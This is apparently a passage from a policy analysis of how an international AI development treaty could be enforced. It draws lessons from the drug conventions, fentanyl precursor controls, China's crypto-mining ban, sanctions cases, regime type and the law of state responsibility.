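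A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the closest match to Khan's stolen designs. Both are easy to copy and very hard to get back. The Swiss government tried to destroy every copy of the Tinner files under its control and missed some. Albright and Rietz noted in 2012 that the Tinner family was suspected of still having centrifuge and weapon designs. A theft of weights could be worse, because a centrifuge design is useless without years of manufacturing, while a thief could run a stolen model on rented chips the same day. Counting chips at the factory would do little to prevent that.

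An implementing law should therefore make it a crime to pass on restricted model weights, and the treaty should require parties to supply each other's courts with witnesses and usable evidence. Such help would have benefited Lerch's prosecutors in 2008. In March 2026, ASEAN officials discussed using their regional legal assistance treaty for export offences, according to UNODA.

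## Drug control as a test of banning valuable goods

Drug traffickers supply a far larger market than Khan's network, which sold to three governments. About 331 million people worldwide use drugs, according to an estimate presented at the United Nations (2026). Almost every government has promised to suppress the drug trade, and the history of that effort shows how well a treaty works when governments must enforce it against private sellers of a very profitable product.

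### How the three conventions work

The Single Convention of 1961 covers opium, heroin, cocaine and cannabis, among other drugs. A 1971 convention covers psychotropic substances, such as amphetamines and sedatives. A third, from 1988, added rules on money laundering and on precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. By April 30, 2026, the three conventions had 186, 184 and 192 parties, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026).

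The law professor Neil Boister, in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, describes international drug control as indirect. Governments deal with the people who make, sell and use drugs, and international bodies only supervise the governments. Negotiators rejected stronger proposals, including an international office to approve exports and a mandatory embargo on violators. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 independent experts, can demand explanations, declare publicly that a party has broken the rules and recommend an embargo, but it can't impose one.

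A lawful shipment of morphine passes through several checks. Each government licenses the companies that make and trade the drug, and files a yearly estimate of how much its hospitals and laboratories need. What the country makes and imports must stay within limits based on that estimate. An importer needs a permit from its own government, and the exporter's government must verify that permit before letting the shipment leave. Both governments then report the trade to the INCB, which looks for figures that don't match. If a government files no estimate, the INCB sets one for it. It did this for 33 countries in 2024, according to its report for that year.

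Parties must also make unlicensed production, possession and trade a crime, within the limits of their constitutions, and punish serious offences adequately.

The 1971 convention was weaker because it contained no system of estimates and required no trade permits for the substances on its two less strict lists. Companies' products were diverted from lawful trade on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s. Starting in 1985, a UN council asked governments to require permits for these substances too, and every major trading country now does. The INCB has identified only one diversion of psychotropic substances from international trade in recent years. Governments closed this gap without amending the treaty, though it took them many years.

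### Little diversion, but record production

In its 2025 report, the INCB describes diversion from the licensed drug trade as very low and says diversion of psychotropic substances has virtually stopped, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). The INCB is judging a system it helps to run, and it relies on reports from governments. By November 2024, 53 governments had not filed their annual figures on narcotics for the previous year. The INCB had also found 685 discrepancies in the psychotropics trade. When it asked governments about similar discrepancies for narcotics, they mostly blamed clerical errors or confusion over transit countries, so the INCB is probably right that little is diverted from international trade.

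Illicit production has grown anyway. Cocaine production reached about 4,100 tons of pure product in 2024, roughly four times as much as a decade earlier, and seizures suggest that methamphetamine production is growing by 13% a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global trade in cocaine methamphetamine is booming* (2026). New psychoactive substances are drugs outside international control, and they are often designed to remain so. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counted 755 of them on the market in 2024, including 118 that had never appeared before.

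A trafficker who can grow coca or cook methamphetamine has little need to bribe a licensed manufacturer. Low diversion is therefore partly due to the permits and partly due to traffickers having an easier source.

Afghanistan's ban on drug production cut its opium harvest by 95% in 2023, which shows that a government can sometimes shut down a drug's source. But traffickers had large stocks, which UNODC expects to last until the end of 2026, and buyers may then turn to synthetic opioids more dangerous than heroin. An AI treaty that stopped chip production would face the same delay, because millions of existing chips would keep working.

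### Why enforcement raises prices without ending supply

*Risks and Prices* (1986), by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, explains that drug dealers want to be paid for risking prison, robbery and murder. This risk premium makes an illegal drug much more expensive than it would otherwise be. Becker's formula for deterrence treats the gain from an offence as fixed, but in a drug market the gain can rise with the danger until someone is willing to take the risk.

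Cocaine sold in the United States around 2000 is a good example. These rounded prices are for one pure kilogram:

| Stage | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Coca leaf at a Colombian farm | $650 |
| Cocaine ready for export from Colombia | $1,000 |
| Wholesale, on arrival in the United States | $20,000 |
| Small purchases on the street | More than $100,000 |

Most of the price increase happens after the drug leaves Colombia, so seizures hurt traffickers less than the street values in police announcements suggest. If customs seized half of all shipments, a smuggler would have to buy two kilograms to deliver one. The extra kilogram would cost $1,000, less than 1% of the street price. Even at a seizure rate of 80%, the four extra kilograms would cost less than 4% of the street price. Lost boats and imprisoned crews cost traffickers more than the lost drugs do.

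Suppose a courier carrying ten kilograms charges $50,000, or $5,000 a kilogram, for the risk of prison. If police doubled that risk and the courier doubled the charge, each kilogram would cost $5,000 more on arrival. That would raise the price by 25% at the border but by at most 5% on the street, if later dealers only passed on the extra cost. If they marked up their prices in proportion, the street price would also rise by 25%. Reuter and Kleiman expected pressure on importers to have only a modest effect on retail prices.

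The markup overstates how much prohibition raises drug prices, because lawful goods also cost money to ship and sell, and drug dealers pay no sales tax. But Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, concluded that prohibition itself raises prices far above those likely in a legal market. They found little evidence that more arrests, imprisonment or seizures raised prices further, though the studies were few and had serious problems.

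Nobody knows exactly what share of the world's cocaine governments seize. UNODC's figures for 2023 were about 3,700 tons produced and 2,275 tons seized. The production figure is for pure cocaine, but the seizures include whatever dealers had mixed in, so the seizure rate was lower than the 61% these figures suggest. If the seized drugs were 60% pure, the rate was 37%, and if they were 85% pure, it was 52%. The production figure is also an estimate, based on the area planted with coca and assumed yields.

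Cocaine seizures have risen along with production, so higher seizures don't show that supply is falling. UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures* reports a correlation of 0.95 between the two from 2005 to 2024. UNODC also estimates that the amount available to users after seizures could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024.

Traffickers also adapt to enforcement in ways that a price calculation leaves out. Courts convicted about 2.2 million people of drug offences in 2024, many for use or possession, and the cocaine trade still set records. When police arrest a street dealer, somebody else usually takes the job. Smugglers who supply Europe moved from the big North Sea ports to smaller ones in France, Portugal and Spain. In 2024, seizures fell in Belgium and the Netherlands but rose in France and Spain, according to UNODC's *Cocaine seizures in focus*.

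Traffickers can also use their profits to bribe the officials who are supposed to stop them. Genaro García Luna ran Mexico's federal police as security minister from 2006 to 2012, while the government was waging a military campaign against the cartels. An American jury found in 2023 that he had taken bribes from the Sinaloa cartel, and a judge sentenced him to more than 38 years in prison. A treaty body that counted Mexican police officers or arrests during those years would have badly overestimated the government's capacity to enforce the law.

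### China and fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so potent that traffickers can send it by post. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) traced 97% of the high-purity fentanyl seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017 to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). China began controlling two fentanyl precursors in February 2018, according to the DEA's *China Announces Scheduling Controls On Two Fentanyl Precursor Chemicals* (2018). In May 2019 it controlled all fentanyl-related substances as a class, so that chemists could no longer make a legal version by slightly altering the molecule.

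The class ban nearly ended direct shipments to the United States but did much less to reduce the supply of fentanyl there. Chinese companies sold precursors, and Mexican criminal groups turned them into the finished drug. Felbab-Brown (2022), in *China and Synthetic Drugs Control*, judged that China was still the main source of American fentanyl, though now indirectly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, there are at least three ways to make the drug, each with different precursors, and criminals have adapted them to use chemicals that are easier to buy.

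Governments then had to control chemicals one by one. The UN put seven fentanyl precursors under international control between 2017 and 2024. China controlled the last of these in June 2025, about six months after the UN's latest additions took effect. In November 2025 it began requiring licences to export 13 precursors to the United States, Canada and Mexico. Until then, the list of destinations requiring such licences had covered only Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, according to Global Sanctions' *China adds US, Mexico & Canada* (2025). China added more chemicals around the time of Trump's meetings with Xi in May and September 2026.

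Some evidence suggests that the later controls worked. The DEA says that some Chinese companies may have become reluctant to sell controlled precursors abroad, and that many fentanyl producers in Mexico may be struggling to get key ingredients. In March 2025, governments used the INCB's advance-notice system for exports to stop three tons of a newly controlled precursor, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl.

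American deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, fell from a peak of 77,695 in the year to June 2023 to about 48,000 in 2024 and about 37,393 in 2025. Nearly three-quarters of the fall came before China completed its list or required the new export licences, so it is hard to credit the newest controls with much of it. Earlier Chinese measures could have helped. China took three rounds of action between November 2023 and August 2024, the last covering three precursors, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Acting Spokesperson Sean Savett on the PRC's Announcement* (2024). Liu (2026) told a House hearing that Chinese controls may have contributed to a wider disruption of supply, but that nobody has established that they reduced deaths. Other possible causes include better access to treatment and to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and changes among users and cartels.

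Substitution has continued with nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids that includes some stronger than fentanyl. Nitazenes have killed hundreds of people in Europe since late 2022, and China later controlled them as a class too. The US State Department complained in 2025 that China often failed to act against companies selling chemicals not yet on a list. This could reflect weak enforcement or a lack of interest in an American problem, and judging which requires looking at China's wider record.

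The MIRI draft avoids one of these problems by defining chips by their performance instead of listing models, much as China defined fentanyl by class. A renamed or slightly redesigned chip would still be covered. Better training methods, which let developers use fewer chips, are harder to deal with.

### Comparing drugs with AI chips

Chips are about as easy to smuggle as cocaine. An H100 on a plug-in card weighs a little over a kilogram and cost about $31,000 in 2025. Seventeen cards, enough for the smallest cluster the MIRI draft covers, weigh about 20 kilograms, which is under the usual airline limit for one suitcase. The two trades differ mainly at the source and the destination.

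| | Illegal drugs | Leading AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Value per kilogram | Cocaine: about $20,000 wholesale in the United States around 2000 | About $26,000 for an H100 card, or $1,900 for a complete eight-chip server |
| Producers | Hundreds of thousands of coca-growing households, and many small laboratories for synthetic drugs | One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors |
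| Buyers | About 25 million cocaine users | Many lawful buyers, but few who would attempt a banned training run |
| Lifetime | Gone after one use | Several years |
| Power needed to use them | None | About 16 to 22 kilowatts for sixteen H100s |
| Effect of one missed shipment | Limited harm | Possibly a catastrophe, on the MIRI draft's premise |

An AI treaty's biggest advantage over drug control is that advanced chips have few producers. Nobody can make an H100 in a makeshift laboratory, and if TSMC stopped production, no small producer could take over, as another farmer can when a drug crop is lost. The smaller number of buyers should help too. Reuter and Kleiman thought enforcement had restricted heroin use much more successfully than marijuana or cocaine use, partly because the markets for those two drugs were so large. Power use can help inspectors detect large sites but not small ones.

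The durability of chips makes a ban on them harder to enforce. A regular cocaine user has to keep buying, and each purchase gives the police another chance to catch them, whereas a developer who buys smuggled chips can avoid the black market for years afterwards.

Raising the price of AI chips would also do less to protect the public than raising the price of drugs. A higher drug price can keep some people from trying a drug or lead others to use less, so enforcement can do some good even when it misses tons of cocaine. In a review of Reuter's work, Aziani (2026) argues that governments can get many of prohibition's intended benefits with lighter enforcement. But if smuggling tripled the price of sixteen H100s to $1.5 million, it would put off most start-ups, while any rich person who badly wanted the chips could still afford them.

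Under a treaty meant only to slow AI development, that might be good enough. Wagman's proposal, for example, allows for some undetected cheating, but the MIRI draft does not. Suppose 20 groups attempted a banned training run and the authorities had a 90% chance of stopping each one independently. That would be an excellent rate for drug enforcement, but the chance of stopping all 20 would be only 12%. If the chance of stopping each group were 99%, the chance of stopping them all would be 82%, which is still poor odds if one successful run could be fatal.

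### Whether chips are more like licensed medicines

Someone more hopeful about an AI treaty could object that cocaine is the wrong comparison. Known companies make and sell AI chips, most customers have lawful uses for them, and the chips have serial numbers. In these respects they resemble morphine, whose licensed trade works well. Drug control fails because of illicit production, and almost no chips are produced illicitly.

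This is a strong argument, and parts of the medicines system would be worth copying. Each government could file a yearly estimate of the chips its declared data centres needed, and exporters could not ship more than that. The Technical Body could set the estimate for any government that didn't file one, including those outside the treaty. An exporting government would also need a genuine import permit before approving a sale. The estimates would need to count chips already in the country, because chips accumulate while medicines get used up.

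But a permit system for chips would come under much more pressure. A drug trafficker who can't obtain licensed morphine can buy illicit opium or fentanyl, whereas someone who can't buy a licensed chip has few alternatives to a smuggled one. The low rate of diversion for medicines may therefore understate the rate to expect for chips. The smuggling of chips into China, which Beijing did not help to stop, shows how strong the demand can be.

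Strict controls can also keep goods from people who need them. Average medical use of opioids in Africa in 2023 was less than half the level that the INCB calls "very inadequate", although raw material was plentiful worldwide. Cost, poor training, fear of addiction and governments' underestimates of their own needs all contributed. A poor country with a weak AI regulator might likewise end up with too few chips for its hospitals and universities.

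Control of medicines is weakest after the drugs have cleared customs. The North American opioid crisis began when companies aggressively marketed legal painkillers and doctors overprescribed them. Between 2002 and 2013, the DEA raised the American production quota for oxycodone by almost 400%. Distributors sent about nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of roughly 400 people. The companies had to report such sales to the DEA, so the government had records of the problem but acted far too late.

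An AI regulator could fail in the same way, even with a perfect chip register, if it approved whatever amount the industry said it needed. To reduce this risk, a treaty could have the Technical Body review each country's estimates before they took effect and require national regulators to investigate any buyer whose purchases far exceeded its declared use.

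## Authoritarian and democratic states compared

A one-party state may look better placed than a democracy to enforce an AI treaty. If China's leaders decided to stop a training run, no judge could suspend the order, no industry group could openly campaign against it, and no opposition party could win an election by promising to scrap it. An American president would face all three obstacles. A one-party government also seems suited to maintaining a halt that might have to last for decades, because it expects to stay in power that long.

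This argument is reasonable, but it mainly concerns the power to give orders. A government also has to find out whether people are obeying, and it has to want to enforce the rule even when that means giving something up. In *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann separated the first two requirements, calling the ability to act without negotiating with society "despotic" power and the ability to carry out decisions across the whole country "infrastructural" power. A state can have a lot of despotic power but little infrastructural power, or the reverse.

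### Orders to companies that Beijing can see

Chinese regulators can act against large companies quickly. In November 2020 they halted the stock market launch of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the previous month. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), less than four months after announcing an investigation. Alibaba accepted the penalty. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025.

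The campaign against technology companies ended almost as abruptly as it began. By the spring of 2022 the economy was slowing, and the leadership promised to support the same companies. When no court or legislature can block it, a government can drop a policy as easily as it adopts one, so relying on such a government to maintain a halt for decades is risky.

Beijing has also used informal orders to control AI researchers. DeepSeek staff began surrendering their passports in March 2025, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, though Reuters could not immediately verify this (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). By September the requirement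 covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to InternetUA's summary of a later Bloomberg report. The government also made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China.

Travel limits could stop a researcher from taking a banned training method abroad, but they would also make it harder for a witness to leave the country and report a violation. A government that treats its engineers as strategic assets may be reluctant to allow the interviews with American officials that Article IX of the MIRI draft would require.

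The Chinese government also influences which chips companies buy. In September 2025, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. The smuggling of more powerful chips is weak evidence of how well Beijing can control buyers, because the government has had no strong reason to stop it.

### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

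China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is a closer test, because it targeted computing hardware that owners could hide. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by competing to solve numerical puzzles on specialised machines. In May 2021 a State Council committee called for a crackdown, and over the next few weeks provincial governments ordered mines to close and power companies to stop supplying them. In a national notice that September, the government listed mining among the industries it intended to eliminate.

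Researchers measure mining by its hash rate, the number of guesses the machines make each second. One exahash is a billion billion guesses. The table combines estimates from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance with later ones from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor.

| Date | China's estimated share of world Bitcoin mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
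| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

China's ban did not end Bitcoin mining there, although it seemed to at first. In October 2021, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining in China. Seven months later, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) showed that China had regained second place among Bitcoin-mining countries in September 2021.

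The reported zero was probably wrong. Cambridge relies on mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines and share the rewards, to report where their members connect from. Miners using a virtual private network (VPN) can appear to be in another country. Germany, for example, had 3% of world mining in the data, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining there. A jump from nothing to 30 exahashes a second within a month would also have been very hard, because finding or building hidden sites takes time. The researchers thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped, and had disguised their location until the danger seemed to have passed.

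The ban did shut down many machines, though. Analysts can calculate the world's total mining capacity from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, so a VPN can't distort it. Cambridge's figures imply that the total averaged about 149 exahashes a second in January 2021, and it fell to 57 on June 27. Many miners then moved abroad, and American capacity rose from 26 exahashes a second in June 2021 to 71 in January 2022.

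Five years after the ban, China is still the third-largest Bitcoin mining country, behind the United States and Russia. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) puts China's capacity at about 115 exahashes a second, nearly three times Cambridge's figure for January 2022. China's share of global capacity is lower than it was in Cambridge's data because mining grew faster elsewhere, and perhaps partly because the two sources use different methods. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) bases its estimates on pool data, machine sales and the spread of mining software. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) notes that public data doesn't show where in China the machines are.

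Chinese authorities are still trying to enforce the ban on Bitcoin mining. Shutdowns in Xinjiang in December 2025 took about 13% of China's mining capacity offline, but Philpot concluded that operators had mostly relocated. Chinese capacity fell by about another 4% in the latest quarter. Capacity in the United States, where mining is legal, fell by 8% in the same period, so low Bitcoin prices may explain the Chinese decline just as well as enforcement does.

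By Philpot's figures, modern mining machines use 14 to 17 joules per trillion guesses, and the older ones that now lose money use 25 or more. At 14 to 25 joules, China's illegal miners would need 1.6 to 2.9 gigawatts. Even 1.6 gigawatts would power more than a million H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling.

Some officials protected miners. Xiao Yi, the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, gave a mining company subsidies and electricity between 2017 and 2021. The company ran about 160,000 machines and used roughly a tenth of the city's power. Xiao had subordinates falsify statistics to hide this. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for abuse of power and bribery.

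AI training would be easier to find than mining in one respect. Mining machines work independently, so owners can spread them across small sites with cheap power, while chips that train a large model usually need fast connections to each other. But a cluster of seventeen H100s is smaller than many hidden mines. Beijing might try harder than it did with mining if it feared a catastrophe, since it saw mining mainly as a financial risk and a waste of energy. Even so, enforcement like that against mining would fall far short of the MIRI draft's standard.

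### Local officials and what reaches Beijing

China's central government writes the rules, but local officials do much of the enforcement, and their careers depend heavily on growth and investment. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Greenstone, He and colleagues measured the problem in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). When China switched to automatic air monitors that sent readings straight to the central government, recorded particle pollution rose by 35%.

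Local interests could undermine an AI treaty in the same way, even if no national leader decided to break it. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would halt development of the most powerful AI for 20 years and rely on national regulators that are largely independent of politicians. China has no such regulator, and its one-party system makes one unlikely. If a laboratory became the pride of its province, as the speech-recognition company iFlytek is in Anhui, local officials might help it write its safety assessments, delay inspections and filter the information that reached Beijing. National regulators might then overlook one under-reported training run to protect an important company, which would make it harder to act against the next one. The laboratory could also train parts of a model on separate clusters, each below the legal limit, and combine the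 parts later.

China's civil nuclear industry suggests a partial remedy. Its regulators belong to a party-led government, but they are technically competent and work alongside IAEA inspectors. By most accounts, this has worked well. An AI treaty could likewise require competence and outside verification instead of formal independence. Chip logs could go directly to both the national agency and the Technical Body, as the air readings did. The Technical Body could also train and equip provincial offices, which would let its staff observe those offices without accusing them of anything.

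Large Chinese technology companies generally have Communist Party committees, which could help pass orders to laboratories. But committee members who depend on the company's success, or on local leaders who want it to succeed, might not report its violations.

Chinese regulators often enforce rules in short campaigns. Between April and June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration took action against more than 3,500 AI products, over ten times the number of generative AI services it had registered by the end of 2024. The categories differ, but the comparison suggests that many products openly broke the rules until the campaign began. Campaigns are a poor way to enforce a ban on training, because a developer who needs two weeks of computing can wait until a campaign ends.

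Registration doesn't guarantee close supervision either. According to InternetUA's summary of a Gizmodo report, the regulator was checking in September 2026 whether the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. If they had, the regulator hadn't known which model was answering people on two of the country's best-known services.

Censorship also discourages warnings. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. An engineer who noticed an illegal training run at a company the government favoured would have similar reason to keep quiet. Foreigners sometimes discover violations first, as they did with the banned gas CFC-11.

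### Li Fangwei and the will to enforce

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, ran metals and graphite companies in Dalian, China. American authorities accused him of being a principal supplier to Iran's missile programme. China had voted for UN sanctions against Iran, so his case shows how the country enforced a rule it had accepted but that mattered more to foreigners.

The United States imposed sanctions on Li's company LIMMT in 2004 and spent years sending Beijing evidence. Forbes' *China’s Nuclear Comprador for Iran* (2015) summarises leaked American cables from 2006 to 2009, in which Chinese officials variously said that they had revoked LIMMT's licence, that such investigations took time, and that some of Li's exports fell into a legal "gray area". In June 2008 an official said that customs had confiscated goods and that LIMMT "no longer exists", according to WikiLeaks' *Cable 08BEIJING2391*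 (2008). The Chinese government had also barred Li from registering new companies, but said it lacked the evidence to prosecute him.

Li then apparently used the names of his mother and other relatives, according to The Diplomat's *Wanted* (2014). In April 2014 the U.S. Department of Justice charged him over more than 165 transactions in U.S. dollars, worth about $8.5 million, and announced that it had seized nearly $6.9 million. The State Department offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. Reuters (2014) reported that China's foreign ministry objected to the sanctions but promised to "seriously deal" with any violations of Chinese law. Liu's *Karl Lee, where is he now?* (2018) found that Li's network was still exporting goods with possible military uses to Iran and its neighbours.

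Poor information was part of the problem. The Americans sometimes asked China to act against companies that had closed or had never existed, and the 26 company names in the 2014 indictment matched only 12 documented companies. Researchers at King's College London worked this out, partly from Chinese databases, and found that all 12 used at least one of two contact addresses. But the Chinese police could have made the same connection. The government probably didn't care enough, whether because someone protected Li or because officials resented American pressure.

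China may eventually have imprisoned Li. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) describes a documentary with circumstantial evidence that he was arrested in 2019, including a neighbour's account. According to *The talented Mr Lee* (Gibson, 2024), no official source has confirmed the arrest. American prosecutors accuse one of Li's associates of supplying Iran with graphite suitable for missiles until September 2022, so the business may have continued without him. If the arrest happened, it came 15 years after the first American sanctions. China's silence has left other governments unable to tell whether it enforced its own rules. That uncertainty would be a serious problem under an AI treaty.

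### Courts, lobbying and elections in the United States and Europe

Democratic governments can act quickly too. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, two days after announcing that it had questioned the company. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter made Anthropic disable two models almost immediately. Democratic governments have more trouble making such orders last.

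In democratic states, companies can challenge enforcement in court. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. The dispute shows why companies need courts, since an agency with the power to stop dangerous training could also use it to punish a critic. But a developer could also sue just to gain time, and a large data centre could pass the MIRI draft's ceiling on training compute within hours.

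Lobbying can weaken a law before it takes effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies objected, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that the maximums would fall to $1 million and $3 million. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, had already chosen the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. In Europe, more than 40 companies asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk systems by more than a year.

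Industry doesn't always get the policies it wants. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had supported a freeze. Chinese companies also try to influence their government, but mostly in private, so their successes are harder to count.

Elections bring sharper changes. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Policy can also shift without an election. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and agreed in December to allow sales of the more powerful H200. An act of Congress would be harder to undo than these rules, though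 a president can leave an act largely unenforced, as happened when the Treasury retreated on company ownership.

Democracies have a clearer advantage in uncovering misconduct. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reporting violations of the AI Act. The United States also has several authorities that can act independently, so California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion without waiting for the federal government.

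A free press is much less useful against small secret projects. Journalists need a source or a paper trail, and a hidden cluster may provide neither.

### Research on regimes and compliance

More democratic countries made stronger political commitments on climate change between 1990 and 2004, but the effect of democracy on emissions was unclear. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer found this by comparing 185 countries in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009). They suggested that democracies found it easier to sign agreements than to change how their citizens lived, and domestic enforcement of an AI treaty has to solve the same problem.

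Democracies have a better record of keeping military alliances. Brett Ashley Leeds studied wartime alliances in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) and found that non-democratic states and major powers were more likely to break their commitments. States were also more likely to do so if their power or political institutions had changed since they made the promise. China's power could change in this way without a new government, because as it makes more of its own AI chips, the threat of losing foreign ones will do less to keep it in a treaty. However, alliances are an imperfect guide to AI treaties because a government can honour an alliance largely by ordering its own army to fight.

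Authoritarian states also differ from one another. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found in *Making It Personal* (2014) that dictatorships built around one leader were considerably more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons. A leader with few rivals can more easily ignore advisers who warn about the consequences. This is a reason for caution about China, where Xi Jinping has concentrated power in himself. However, China had nuclear weapons before he took power, and the finding doesn't directly concern AI.

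A government with more control doesn't necessarily have better information. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of night-time lights and estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about a third. Some of this is propaganda for the public, but if lower-level officials inflate the figures, leaders may be misled too.

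The quality of the civil service matters within each group. *Obstinate and Inefficient* (2010), by Tanja Börzel and colleagues, compared violations of EU law by member states, all of them democracies. States with less efficient bureaucracies broke the law more often, as did more powerful states. An AI treaty led by the United States and China would depend on two very powerful states.

None of this research tests a treaty like the MIRI draft, and most studies cover agreements that governments joined because they expected to find the terms acceptable. The evidence still supports a rough division. China is better at commanding companies it knows about. The United States and the EU are better at discovering violations that several people know of, and at letting outsiders check whether they have enforced the rules. Willingness to enforce depends more on what the current leaders want than on the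 type of government. It can change quickly in either system, but other governments are more likely to notice the change in a democracy.

The two kinds of state would therefore need different safeguards. China's partners should ask for monitoring that bypasses provincial officials and for public records of prosecutions. The United States' partners should ask for a statute that the next president can't revoke and for quick court hearings on shutdown orders.

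## When a government complies but its companies do not

A company could complete a banned training run in a rented warehouse even if its government had passed every law an AI treaty requires, hired inspectors and opened the country's data centres to foreigners. The treaty would have failed to prevent the run, but perhaps only the company would have broken a rule. Other governments would have to work out whether the state owes them anything, whether it is telling the truth, and what they can do before the next run finishes.

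### When a state answers for a private act

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the basic rules in its articles on *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). No treaty contains these articles, but courts treat many of them as binding custom. A state commits a wrongful act only if conduct attributable to it, which can include a failure to act, breaches one of its obligations. Officials' conduct is attributable to the state, but a company's generally isn't unless the state gave the company public powers, directed or controlled its conduct, or later adopted that conduct as its own.

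The International Court of Justice applied these principles in 1980, after militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran. The Court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, because nobody had shown that the militants were acting for the state, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation, it became Iran's own act. A government that discovered an illegal training run and quietly kept the model might likewise become responsible for the run itself.

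The fullest judicial explanation of what a state must do to prevent harm by private actors comes from a case about deep-sea mining. A company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island country with about ten thousand people, had sponsored a company and feared that an accident could cost more than it could pay. Its concern led to *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The chamber held that a sponsor's duty "to ensure" that its contractor obeys the rules is a duty of due diligence. The state must do its utmost, and must take more care with riskier activities, but it doesn't have to guarantee that the contractor complies.

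A court that followed the seabed opinion would probably read "ensures", in the MIRI draft's rule on covered clusters, as a duty to try very hard rather than a guarantee, which would weaken the draft. The verb "prevents" in the draft's Article I may be no stronger. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide is a duty of conduct, because no state can be bound to succeed whatever the circumstances. Negotiators who want a guarantee would have to state it explicitly.

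The seabed chamber found that a sponsoring state could not meet its duty of due diligence with a contract alone, partly because outsiders could not check it. The state also needed laws, regulations and active supervision. The treaty the chamber was interpreting expressly mentions laws, but the reasoning suits AI well. A government that relied on a voluntary accord with its laboratories would struggle to show that it had been diligent.

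The International Court of Justice took a similar approach to greenhouse gases in a July 2025 advisory opinion. The court said that a state must regulate private emitters and enforce the rules. A state that fails to do so is responsible for that failure, even if the emissions themselves are not attributable to it. It is not responsible if it takes every measure within its power and the harm still happens.

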